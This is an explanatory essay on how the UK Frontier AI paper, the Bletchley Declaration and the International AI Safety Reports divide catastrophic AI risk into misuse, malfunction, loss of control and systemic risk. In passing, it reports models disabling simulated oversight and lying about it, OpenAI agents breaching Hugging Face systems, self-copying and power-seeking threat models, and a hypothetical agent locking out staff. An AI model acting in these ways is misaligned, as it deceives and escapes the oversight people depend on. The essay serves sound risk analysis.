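# How government and international AI safety reports divide catastrophic risk into routes

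## The documents and the question they answer

Since 2023 governments have published or commissioned a series of documents about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their writers sort the dangers into kinds, such as deliberate misuse of an AI system and loss of control over one. The sorting bears on a question that divides researchers. In one well-known picture of an AI catastrophe, a system acquires goals that its makers did not intend and then gathers power in order to pursue them. Must a catastrophe happen in that way, or could AI lead to one by other routes? (A route here is simply a causal path from AI to large-scale harm.)

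In July 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award laureate who contributed to most of these documents, described at least two routes to catastrophic harm. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he warned that science offers no guarantee against such harm from increasingly capable AI, whether the AI causes it "on its own" or malicious users cause it with the AI's help. He was speaking as co-chair of a new United Nations panel of 40 experts. The older documents divide these routes further, and a reader needs a few terms to follow them.

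### Misalignment, power-seeking and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) defines misalignment as an AI system's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. It leaves open whose intentions or values count, which may be those of the developers, the users, a particular community or society as a whole. In the usual example, researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin in a video game, and during training the coin always sat in the same spot. When the coin turned up somewhere else, the system ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned to go there rather than to get the coin as the researchers intended.

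Nothing in the coin game is dangerous, and the system did not seek power. Official documents also apply the word "misaligned" to systems that do little or no harm. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper of October 2023, lists misaligned systems that organisations were already using: recommendation algorithms that increase the consumption of extremist content, and medical algorithms that misdiagnosed patients in the United States. *Frontier AI* also says that discrimination by a biased model can count as an alignment problem, since the developers did not intend it.

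The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also defines misalignment in two ways. Its summary calls systems misaligned when they have goals that conflict with human intentions, but the fuller discussion a few pages later requires only a propensity for conflicting behaviour. The second test is much easier to apply, because anyone can observe that a recommendation algorithm pushes extremist videos, while it is far from obvious that the algorithm has a goal at all.

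Power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system increases its own influence or resources, or reduces human control over it. The UK paper and the 2025 report both contain the idea, but neither has a glossary entry for the term. The UK government briefly sets out why a system might seek power even if power is not its ultimate goal. Developers do not know how to guarantee that a system pursues only the goals they intend. Many of the unintended goals it might have would be easier to reach with less human control, because people could otherwise correct the system or switch it off first. A system that consistently acts to advance its goals might therefore reduce human control without anyone telling it to.

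Bengio and colleagues, for example, cite a laboratory study in which researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Models disabled the simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. Because the oversight was simulated and the instruction strongly encouraged such behavior, the study is evidence that models can behave this way, but much weaker evidence that they would do so unprompted.

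Misalignment and power-seeking can each occur without the other. The system in the coin game is misaligned but does not seek power. As an example of power-seeking without misalignment, the UK government describes a bad actor who gives a system an objective such as self-preservation. The system would then resist human control because its user wanted it to, and the user would be at fault.

People fear that all this could lead to loss of control, a term whose definition has changed. In the 2025 report, Bengio describes scenarios in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". In 2026, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the definition to cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, though their glossary still has the older wording. Suppose a model had copied itself to servers that its developer could neither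 find nor reach. Switching off the original would not stop the copies, so the developer would have lost control in this sense. Researchers call such cases active loss of control, because the system itself undermines human control. They call it passive when people hand over decisions and stop exercising real oversight, which can happen without any system seeking power.

The newest official definition is looser. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes loss of control as humans being unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" a system that acts autonomously, and does not require the situation to last. The panel was responding to an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent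 here is a system that takes long sequences of actions towards a goal with little human involvement. The panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", as Bengio put it. Because people did stop the agents, the episode probably wasn't a loss of control under the 2026 report's definition, though one could argue that it was a brief one under the panel's. The panel draws a modest immediate lesson, that someone had neglected basic cybersecurity, and a graver one, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own.

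### Who wrote the documents, and with what authority

The UK government published *Frontier AI* on 25 October 2023 to inform discussions at the first AI Safety Summit, which it hosted a week later at Bletchley Park in England. "Frontier AI" was the summit's term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. At the time, that mostly meant the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The paper carries a disclaimer that it does not represent government policy.

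Eight outside experts reviewed the paper: Alexander Babuta, Bengio, Paul Christiano, Sara Hooker, William Isaac, John McDermid, Arvind Narayanan and Irene Solaiman. Their names give it some weight, but according to the acknowledgements they "only provided comments for consideration" and the paper does not represent their views. The UK government chose to focus on evidence for risks, and acknowledged that some experts think some of the risks are overstated. It left out powerful but specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, and asked readers to treat the paper as the start of a conversation.

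The second document, the Bletchley Declaration, came out of the summit itself. The countries attending agreed to it on 1 November, the first of the summit's two days, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The United States and China were both among the parties, according to the Reuters report *28 countries and the EU sign the "Bletchley Declaration" on AI* (James and Suleiman, 2023). New Zealand joined in October 2024.

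*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) states shared views and intentions but sets no legal duties. For instance, the signatories resolve to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, and they look forward to meeting again in 2024. The declaration leaves each country free to make its own "classifications and categorisations of risk", where appropriate, according to national circumstances and law. The signatories therefore did not commit themselves to one shared scheme for dividing up the dangers of AI.

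The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific report, and Bengio became its chair. Three versions have appeared so far. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented interim findings in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul. Its 75 contributing experts included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. It involved 96 experts, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, joined the nominating bodies. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), more than 100 experts contributed to it, and it was meant to inform a summit in India later that month.

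All three documents concern general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The 2026 edition is narrower than its predecessor in one respect. Bengio and colleagues confined it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left broader concerns such as bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to other assessments, including the work of the UN panel. A topic may therefore be missing from the 2026 edition because it was out of scope, so its absence doesn't show that they stopped worrying about it.

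Government backing also changed slightly. Twenty-nine nations each nominated a panel member for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), one fewer than the year before. The missing country is the United States, which had a Department of Commerce official on the panel for both earlier versions.

The report's writers had full discretion over the content of every version, but the report has ties to government and industry. The UK government commissioned it, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, houses the secretariat, as the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report acknowledges. Companies that build the systems under discussion, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, reviewed drafts of both full editions. By 2026 the rules stated explicitly that government nominees gave only technical feedback and that the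 writing team took up comments "where appropriate". This arrangement protects the text from a government veto, but it also means that no government has endorsed the result. Each version carries a disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of the governments that supported it.

The writers make no policy recommendations either. Instead, they describe trade-offs and leave the choice to policymakers. In the 2026 chapter on loss of control, for instance, Bengio and colleagues observe that keeping AI out of critical settings may mean losing some of its benefits, while using it widely in those settings may raise the risk if safeguards are inadequate.

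### Why the kind of document matters

A sentence in a negotiated declaration supports different conclusions from the same sentence in an evidence review. Any party to a negotiation can hold out against a phrase, so the final wording is what every party could accept. At Bletchley, the governments of China, France, Saudi Arabia and the United States all accepted that AI has the potential for catastrophic harm. This is good evidence of a minimum political consensus but poor evidence about the science, since diplomats settled the text. Omissions are even harder to interpret. A danger may be absent because the parties rejected it, because one delegation objected, or because nobody pressed for it. Vague phrases can also help governments agree, since each can interpret them in its own way.

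Contributors to a review do not have to agree, and the review can record their disagreements. The 2025 report states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and the 2024 interim version ends with a section headed "Differing views". In the chapters on risk, many sentences begin with some form of "some experts think". This wording shows that informed people hold a view, but not how many do or whether the other contributors share it. Quoting such a sentence without its opening words can make a minority opinion look like an international finding.

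A discussion paper does not bind anyone, including the government that publishes it, so British officials could take several pages to explain ideas about loss of control that the Declaration covers in only a phrase. For the same reason, the paper is not evidence of what other governments believed in 2023, or even of what the British government had decided to do about loss of control.

The documents are also not independent of one another, because they share contributors. Bengio reviewed the UK paper, then chaired all three versions of the report, and now co-chairs the UN panel. Narayanan and McDermid, who commented on the UK paper, have been senior advisers to every version of the report, and Christiano advised on the first. When the same idea appears in 2023 and again in 2026, this overlap may be part of the reason.

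### What counts as catastrophic

The glossaries of the UK paper and of the 2025 and 2026 reports have no entry for "catastrophic", and the Bletchley Declaration uses the word without explaining it. The Declaration's phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm" implies that catastrophic is worse than serious. According to the UK government, loss of control would be a catastrophic risk only if AI systems had some control over systems with significant impacts, such as military or financial ones, but this leaves open how bad the outcome would have to be. The 2025 report defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, but does not specify how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic. Both full editions place the marginalisation or extinction of humanity at the most severe end of the scale.

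The gap affects the question about routes. Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI system to help design a pathogen that kills a million people. Most people would call that a catastrophe, even though the AI system did only what its users asked. By this standard, a catastrophe need not come from a system that seeks power, and the remaining question is how likely each route is. Some people reserve the word for human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's say over its own future. A million deaths would not qualify by that standard, so anyone who claims that misuse is a separate route to catastrophe has to show that it could do far worse.

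## How the UK paper and the Bletchley Declaration divided the risks in 2023

The UK government's October 2023 discussion paper grouped the dangers of frontier AI under three headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It first described "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that could make many different harms worse.

### Conditions that aggravate many risks

Several of these factors are technical. People can ask a chatbot almost anything, so its developers cannot check in advance how it will respond in every situation. In 2023 users could often get past a model's safeguards just by prompting it to answer affirmatively. Developers also struggled to explain why a model behaved as it did, because it depends on hundreds of billions of numbers that do not correspond neatly to recognisable ideas. They therefore relied heavily on tests, which cannot cover everything a model might do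 after its public release.

What people do with a model is also hard to track. After an open release, anyone can copy the model and remove its safety features fairly cheaply. A company that keeps the model on its own servers has more control, but outsiders can still extract some of the model's abilities. Researchers used responses from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train Alpaca, an open model that lacked GPT-3.5's safety features.

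The other factors concern institutions and markets. Safety standards for AI were at an early stage, and governments had little capacity to check models themselves. The UK government compared AI developers to companies that emit carbon, which have too little reason to prevent damage because they do not pay for all of it. A developer that spends longer on safety may also fall behind its competitors. Training a frontier model costs so much that a few firms could dominate the market, which would leave people with less say over how companies use their data.

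None of these conditions is a route to catastrophe by itself, but a race between companies, for example, might lead them to release a model that is both easier to misuse and harder to control. People who disagree about the routes can therefore still agree about the conditions. Someone who worries only about terrorists and someone who worries only about runaway AI both have reason to want better testing.

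### Societal harms and misuse

Under societal harms, the UK government discussed false information, jobs and bias, and stressed that there were others. A chatbot might invent a fact or suggest a toxic substance as medicine. AI answers in search engines might also draw readers away from the news sites that debunk falsehoods. On jobs, the government identified IT, finance and law as the most exposed sectors, and left open whether new kinds of work would make up for the losses. On bias, it explained that deleting race and gender from the training data often fails because a model can still infer them from names and locations.

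Misuse covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. The government was cautious in assessing the risk from weapons. Models could already give some help with laboratory work, but studies had not yet compared this help with what a person could find through an ordinary web search, and experts disagreed about how much AI would add to the danger. The evidence on cyberattacks was firmer. AI had helped create computer viruses that change over time to avoid detection, and criminals were using it to imitate the voices of people their victims trusted.

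The headings overlap. The same false story counts as a societal harm if a chatbot invents it and a user innocently passes it on, but as misuse if a propagandist asks the chatbot for it. Bias is listed under societal harms, but the government also treats it as a kind of alignment problem, which links it to loss of control.

The headings overlap because each is based on a different feature of an event. Societal harms are defined by who suffers, misuse by what a person intended, and loss of control by what happens to human oversight. If a criminal released an AI agent that nobody could then stop, and it emptied the bank accounts of half a country, the event would fit all three headings. The scheme therefore works better as a checklist than as a way to add up probabilities, since anyone who estimated the risk under each heading and summed the results would count some disasters more than once.

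### The summit's two categories

For the summit at Bletchley Park, the government kept only two of the three headings. *AI Safety Summit*, the UK government's introduction to the event, last updated the day before it began, defines "AI safety" very broadly as the prevention of deliberate or accidental harm, whether physical, psychological or economic, to anyone from a single person to the whole world. The agenda covered only misuse, such as using AI in a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep aligned with their values.

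The government left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation out of the summit's scope because it considered them "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's domestic policy. It listed the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 group of rich democracies among the international bodies already at work, and wanted the summit to complement their efforts. It added that it did not mean to minimise the wider risks. The government was dividing work between institutions, and did not argue that societal harms could never become catastrophic. The summit's two categories are therefore not evidence that only two routes exist.

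### The wording of the Declaration

The Bletchley Declaration has a paragraph for each side of this division. One covers risks in "domains of daily life", including housing, employment, education, health and justice. The signatories raise fairness, privacy, bias, human rights and the danger of deceptive content there, and call all of these issues "critically important".

The declaration's next paragraph covers frontier AI, in which the signatories include some specialised systems with dangerous capabilities that the UK paper had left out. They write that substantial risks may arise from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI that amplifies disinformation. In the paragraph's most quoted sentence, they write that there is potential for "serious, even catastrophic,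 harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

Both sentences sort the risks by human intention. "Deliberate or unintentional" covers every possible harm, so the unintentional category is very wide. It would include a system that gathers power against its makers' wishes, but also one that shuts down an electricity grid by mistake. The earlier phrase "issues of control" is narrower, though a control problem also need not involve a system that seeks power.

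Sorting risks by intention also doesn't separate AI that seeks power from AI that doesn't. Harm from a self-preserving system counts as deliberate if a bad actor asked for that goal, and as unintentional if the system picked it up during training. The Bletchley Declaration mentions neither AI that seeks power nor human extinction. A commenter on the forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* noticed this at the time but still graded the wording "maybe B+".

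The Declaration's signatories accepted that catastrophic harm could be deliberate, which implies that one route to catastrophe begins with a person who wants to cause it. They did not say whether deliberate or unintentional catastrophe was more likely, or how either would unfold.

Two experts quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Bletchley Declaration* read the declaration in nearly opposite ways. Anthony Cohn of the University of Leeds complained that the signatories had concentrated on distant risks from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with broadly human abilities. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London welcomed a shift away from "science fiction inspired existential risks". Both readings are possible because the signatories mentioned catastrophe but did not describe a specific one.

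### The roundtables

The discussions at the summit went beyond its official scope. On the first day, participants held four roundtables on risks. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) briefly summarises them, and the government published these summaries as host, not as its own policy.

| Roundtable | Main finding on risk | Place in the UK paper's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The best models of 2023 made attacks "slightly easier" for less skilled people | Misuse |
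| Unpredictable advances | New capabilities will probably keep surprising even the developers | Closest to a cross-cutting factor |
| Loss of control | Current models pose no existential risk, but nobody can rule it out for future ones | Loss of control |
| Integration into society | Known frontier AI threatens democracy, rights and equality | Societal harms |

Societal harms had their own roundtable, even though the government had said other bodies were better placed to deal with them. Sudden leaps in capability also became a separate topic. A leap shortens the time people have to prepare, but it is not a separate route, since a model that suddenly became better at biology would still cause harm only if someone misused it or something went wrong.

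The summary of the roundtable on loss of control is more explicit than the Declaration, stating that there was not enough evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI "if misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled". It therefore includes misuse as a possible route to existential catastrophe, even though the discussion was about loss of control. Participants also doubted whether anyone could ever build a system that would substantially evade human oversight, but the summary raises the possibility of pausing some frontier development.

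The fourth summary uses "existential" differently, for threats to democracy, human rights and equality. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, also broadened the word in a London speech on the same day, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023). She first used it for cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons that could endanger humanity. She then described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and asked whether that was not existential for him. Her example is a good argument for taking his case seriously, but it changes the word's meaning from a threat to the human species to a threat to one man's life. Both can deserve action, but they don't belong in the same estimate of catastrophic risk.

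### Did the narrow scope distract from present harms?

The best argument for the narrow scope is that other institutions were not yet addressing the risks it covered. The Council of Europe was already negotiating a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, and the G7 had planned work on disinformation. Bletchley gave the United States, China and the European Union a rare chance to discuss whether a model could help someone build a pathogen or escape its developer's control. The UK government (2023) called the outcome a "world-first agreement". Extinction would also be irreversible, whereas a government can withdraw a biased algorithm and compensate at least some of the victims. The limited agenda probably made agreement easier too, because countries that disagree about surveillance and free speech share an interest in keeping weapons away from terrorists.

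Before the summit began, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, human rights groups and academics, objected in the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak*, the British prime minister. They protested that the people most affected by AI had been sidelined. In a passage that UNI Global Union quotes, they called the event "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias. Elena Simperl of King's College London told the Science Media Centre that data-driven systems had been doing documented harm for a decade, and that most of them were far less advanced than frontier models.

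The letter objects to both the topics and the guest list, but the usual reply addresses only the topics. According to the UK government, participants at the summit noted that work on frontier risks does not exclude work on existing harms, and many wanted governments to tackle both at once. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), who directs a research programme on AI futures at Cambridge, took much the same view in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*. He welcomed the breadth of the consensus but warned that attention to frontier AI must not lead to neglect of people whom AI was already harming.

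Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that exposing people to warnings about AI catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The study had 10,800 participants, according to a post by Emma Hoes that appears in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed amount of concern.

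A summit, however, has a fixed number of hours. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction and leaves open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and institutions' agendas. Time that ministers spend on bioweapons leaves less for welfare algorithms, which another forum would then have to take up. The government's defence of the summit's scope therefore depends on how well other bodies handle the harms it left to them.

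Critics of the wider debate also argue that talk of extinction fuels hype and investment, which draws attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps. It suggests that ChatGPT may have attracted the investment and that the boom may have led to the fears of catastrophe. It also argues that more investment need not reduce attention to present harms.

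*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems could magnify other threats to humanity, which would make the two kinds of risk harder to separate. If false information destroyed trust in public health advice, for example, a society might cope much worse with an engineered pandemic. AI would then contribute to a catastrophe without any AI system seeking power. The paper proposes mechanisms but does not estimate how likely they are, so it gives a reason to consider societal harms without showing how much they matter.

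### Later summits

Both routes appeared again in the ministerial statement from Seoul, which is included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In it, 27 countries and the European Union recognised severe risks from models that help people obtain chemical or biological weapons, and from models that evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. This was more concrete than anything in the Bletchley text, but China did not sign it. In the Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, China and 57 other countries wrote about inclusion, jobs, energy and "information integrity", but named neither misuse for attacks nor loss of control. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it, as The Tribune reported. Both endorsed the New Delhi text of February 2026,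 as did China. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 endorsers. Its short passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" mentions neither route, and the word "risk" does not occur in the text. Omissions from a negotiated text prove little about what governments believe, but anyone who wants an official account of the routes after 2024 has to look to the scientific reports.

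## The three categories of the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report and its 2024 interim version sort the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use means someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. In a malfunction, the system fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way, even though its user meant no harm. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. In 2025 Bengio described them as going "beyond the risks directly posed by capabilities of individual models".

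These definitions imply a rule for sorting harms. Harm that someone intended is malicious use. Unintended harm is a malfunction if it came from a system that failed, and systemic if it came from how widely people and organisations use such systems. For example, a chatbot that tells a patient to take the wrong dose has malfunctioned. Translators losing work because chatbots translate well is a systemic harm, since no system has failed.

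The rule is more consistent than the UK government's 2023 scheme because both of its questions concern the cause of an event, whereas each heading in the 2023 scheme was based on a different feature. Loss of control, which had its own heading in 2023, is now one of several kinds of malfunction.

### How the contents changed

| Category | Interim version, May 2024 | First full edition, January 2025 | Second full edition, February 2026 |
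|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; disinformation and manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; dual-use science | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Product functionality; bias and underrepresentation; loss of control | Reliability; bias; loss of control | Reliability; loss of control |
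| Systemic risks | Labour market; global AI divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; global AI research divide; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

The 2024 interim report and the 2025 report use the same three categories, with four, three and six entries respectively. The interim report called research that could help make either medicines or weapons "dual-use science". It did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons because there was too little research, and the 2025 report added chemical weapons. Like the UK paper, the interim report had a separate list of cross-cutting risk factors. The 2025 report covers similar problems in its chapter on risk management.

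The 2026 report has eight entries, down from thirteen. Bengio and colleagues justified the narrower focus on "emerging risks" by what they call the evidence dilemma: governments may choose measures that do not work if they act early, and may leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. They focused on the areas with the least scientific understanding because they considered the dilemma most acute there. The report dropped its sections on bias, the environment, privacy, copyright, the research divide and market concentration, although the note explaining the new scope does not mention the last two.

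One new entry, "human autonomy", covers the effects of AI on people's ability to think for themselves and act on their own decisions. In one clinical study, for instance, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. The entry also includes part of what the 2025 edition treated as passive loss of control.

The change makes the systemic category look much milder. Job losses and weaker judgement build up slowly, whereas a single point of failure (a component whose breakdown disrupts everything that depends on it) could do great damage in a day. The 2026 report still covers this idea in its section on reliability, where Bengio and colleagues note that AI agents built on the same underlying model may all fail in the same way. They add that there is little evidence of this so far in systems that people use.

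### Which entries could end in catastrophe

Many of the entries, such as copyright infringement, could do serious harm without coming near a catastrophe. Those that could plausibly cause one are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks on essential services, loss of control, and shared dependence on a few models. Of these, only loss of control could involve an AI system that seeks power against human wishes, though it could also happen without one.

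The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, 2025) says near the end of its section on loss of control that "catastrophic consequences of general-purpose AI could still be possible without loss of control", and cites malicious use and single points of failure as examples. Just before this, it says that loss of control would not necessarily be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread in large numbers and almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

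The International AI Safety Report treats loss of control as neither necessary nor sufficient for a catastrophe. Of all the documents, it most directly rejects the idea that a catastrophe must come from AI that seeks power, and it does so without the usual qualifier "some experts think".

However, "could still be possible" is a modest claim, with no probability given for either route. The section on single points of failure describes simultaneous breakdowns in finance, healthcare and government, but it does not estimate how many people might die. According to the section, researchers also have no established method for predicting how such failures would spread. Someone who reserves "catastrophe" for human extinction could accept everything in that section and still believe that only runaway AI could cause a catastrophe.

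The 2026 section on loss of control has no equivalent sentence. But Bengio and colleagues evidently still thought that misuse could be catastrophic, because when they discuss openly released models, they write that developers should assess the risk of misuse before release "to avoid catastrophic harm".

### The evidence on malicious use

Concern about biological weapons grew with each edition. In 2024 Bengio saw no strong evidence that existing systems made such weapons easier to obtain than the internet already did. By January 2025 one company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". During 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards, such as filters that block harmful questions and answers. According to Bengio and colleagues, the companies did so because their tests could not rule out that the models would help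 novices build weapons.

The companies had failed to rule out a danger rather than found one, and OpenAI described its safeguards as precautionary. Still, the companies had reasons for concern. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Researchers have also run "uplift studies", which compare how well people do a task with AI and with only the internet. Earlier studies found little or no benefit from AI, but they were small and soon out of date. A more recent one found that models without safeguards helped substantially with tasks that stand in for steps towards acquiring a biological weapon.

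Those stand-in tasks are the main weakness of the evidence. Researchers cannot legally or safely ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they test harmless procedures of similar difficulty and have to guess how far the results carry over. A would-be attacker also needs equipment, controlled materials and considerable practical skill. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think these barriers would still stop most novices. Safeguards on chatbots do not cover specialised biological AI tools, and a survey of 375 such tools found that just 3% had any safeguards.

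The evidence on cyberattacks is richer, because they happen constantly. In 2024 AI systems could hack a very insecure website but could not manage longer operations. The best-known figure in the 2026 edition comes from a competition run by DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department, in which one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities without human help. The executive summary calls these vulnerabilities "present in real software", which is a little misleading, because the fuller account explains that the organisers had planted them in real programs. The system also found some accidental flaws. Such a percentage could not be calculated for ordinary software, because nobody knows how many flaws it contains. The result is good evidence that AI can find vulnerabilities, which is only the first part of an attack.

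Real attackers were also using AI for the later parts of an attack. In November 2025, one developer reported that attackers had used its models for 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. But Bengio and colleagues left open whether AI had increased the overall number or severity of attacks, since better detection could also explain the rising figures.

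Their evidence stops before December 2025. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

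The evidence doesn't show that a catastrophe from either AI-enabled cyberattacks or biological weapons is likely. Cyberattacks with AI are now common, but the damage so far has been far from catastrophic. A single successful biological attack could kill a great many people, but the evidence for concern comes from tests rather than incidents. Incident counts are therefore a poor guide to which of the two is more dangerous.

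### A hospital failure in all three categories

Suppose a hospital's computer systems go down for two days. Staff cannot see test results or drug allergies, surgeons postpone operations, and some patients die.

A criminal gang may have used an AI model to find a flaw in the hospital's network and write ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. That would be malicious use, and the model would have done what the gang wanted.

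If the hospital had instead asked an AI agent to tidy up its patient records and the agent had deleted half of them by mistake, this would be a malfunction, because nobody meant any harm. It would also be a malfunction if the agent had locked the staff out because it had learned to stop people from interrupting its work. Only this last version of the story involves a system seeking power, and the scheme puts it in the same category as the accidental deletion.

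The harm would be systemic if hundreds of hospitals used the same model to manage admissions and a faulty update stopped it everywhere on the same morning. The bug itself would be a malfunction, but the model's wide use would add to the harm, because ambulances couldn't take patients to the next hospital as they could in an ordinary breakdown. Bengio gave a similar warning about healthcare and finance in 2025, and noted that three companies controlled 67% of the market for cloud computing, which much of AI runs on.

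The patients suffer the same harm in each case, but different people could have protected them. The hospital needed better security against the gang, and the model's developer needed better safeguards. To guard against the careless agent, the hospital needed more testing, backups, and a rule that a person must approve deletions. No single hospital could do much about the shared model, because each may have sensibly bought the best product available. Regulators or large buyers would have to ensure that hospitals did not all depend on the same supplier.

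The categories can also combine. If the gang exploited a flaw to make the model that all the hospitals shared misbehave, the event would involve malicious use, a malfunction and a systemic risk at once. This combination is worse than any of the three alone, and the scheme has no separate category for it.

### Where the sorting breaks down

Bengio and colleagues call their categories "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive" and say that a risk may cut across several of them, as some of their own entries do. The 2026 section on manipulation, for example, is under malicious use but also covers people who become dependent on a chatbot without anyone intending it. In 2025 the privacy section was under systemic risks, although it included both accidental leaks, which look like malfunctions, and criminals who use AI to work out private facts about their victims.

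The case of a person who tells an AI system to resist human control is harder to classify. The UK paper also raised this case, and in 2025 Bengio warned that a single motivated person with a sufficiently capable system might be enough to cause a loss of control. The person acts deliberately, which suggests malicious use, but both full editions discuss the case under malfunctions, in the section on loss of control.

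The person's motive makes the case even harder to classify. Some people might want to cause harm, but others might sincerely believe that humans should give way to superior machines, or might have grown attached to an AI system and want to free it. The latter do not intend harm, so the answer to the sorting rule's first question is "no". The system is also following its instructions, so it could escape human control without a malicious user or a malfunction in the ordinary sense.

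The Hugging Face incident of summer 2026 raises the opposite difficulty. It looks like a cyberattack, but it counts as a malfunction under the sorting rule because no human attacker had told OpenAI's agents to break in. An official who looked for the risk of AI break-ins only under "malicious use" would have missed it.

The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, to mean large-scale harm linked to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. In the International AI Safety Report, the first three belong mainly under malicious use and the last under malfunctions. Job losses, the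 report's standard example of a systemic risk, are not on the EU's list.

The EU classifies risks mainly by the scale of the harm, while the International AI Safety Report classifies them by cause. Both full editions of the report include a note about the difference, but it is easy to miss. When an EU official calls loss of control a systemic risk, the official means roughly that the harm could be very large, not that it would come from the widespread use of AI.

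### The system-safety critique

Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, makes a deeper objection in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Dobbe argues that the first full edition of the report, also from 2025, frames safety too much in technical terms. Dobbe works in system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with dangerous software for decades. Its practitioners think that accidents come from the way machines, people, organisations and rules interact, so they do not treat safety as a property of the software alone. The edition acknowledges the need for system-safety approaches, but Dobbe thinks the analysis should include social and organisational factors from the beginning rather than add them afterwards.

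In the case of the hospital agent that deleted the records, the word "malfunction" directs attention to the agent. A system-safety engineer would also ask who gave it permission to delete files, why there was no backup, and whether nurses had noticed earlier mistakes but had nobody to tell. The engineer might even conclude that the agent had correctly followed a badly written instruction and that every other part of the system had worked as designed. The case would then fit none of the three categories well, because nothing failed, nobody intended harm, and a single hospital is hardly widespread deployment.

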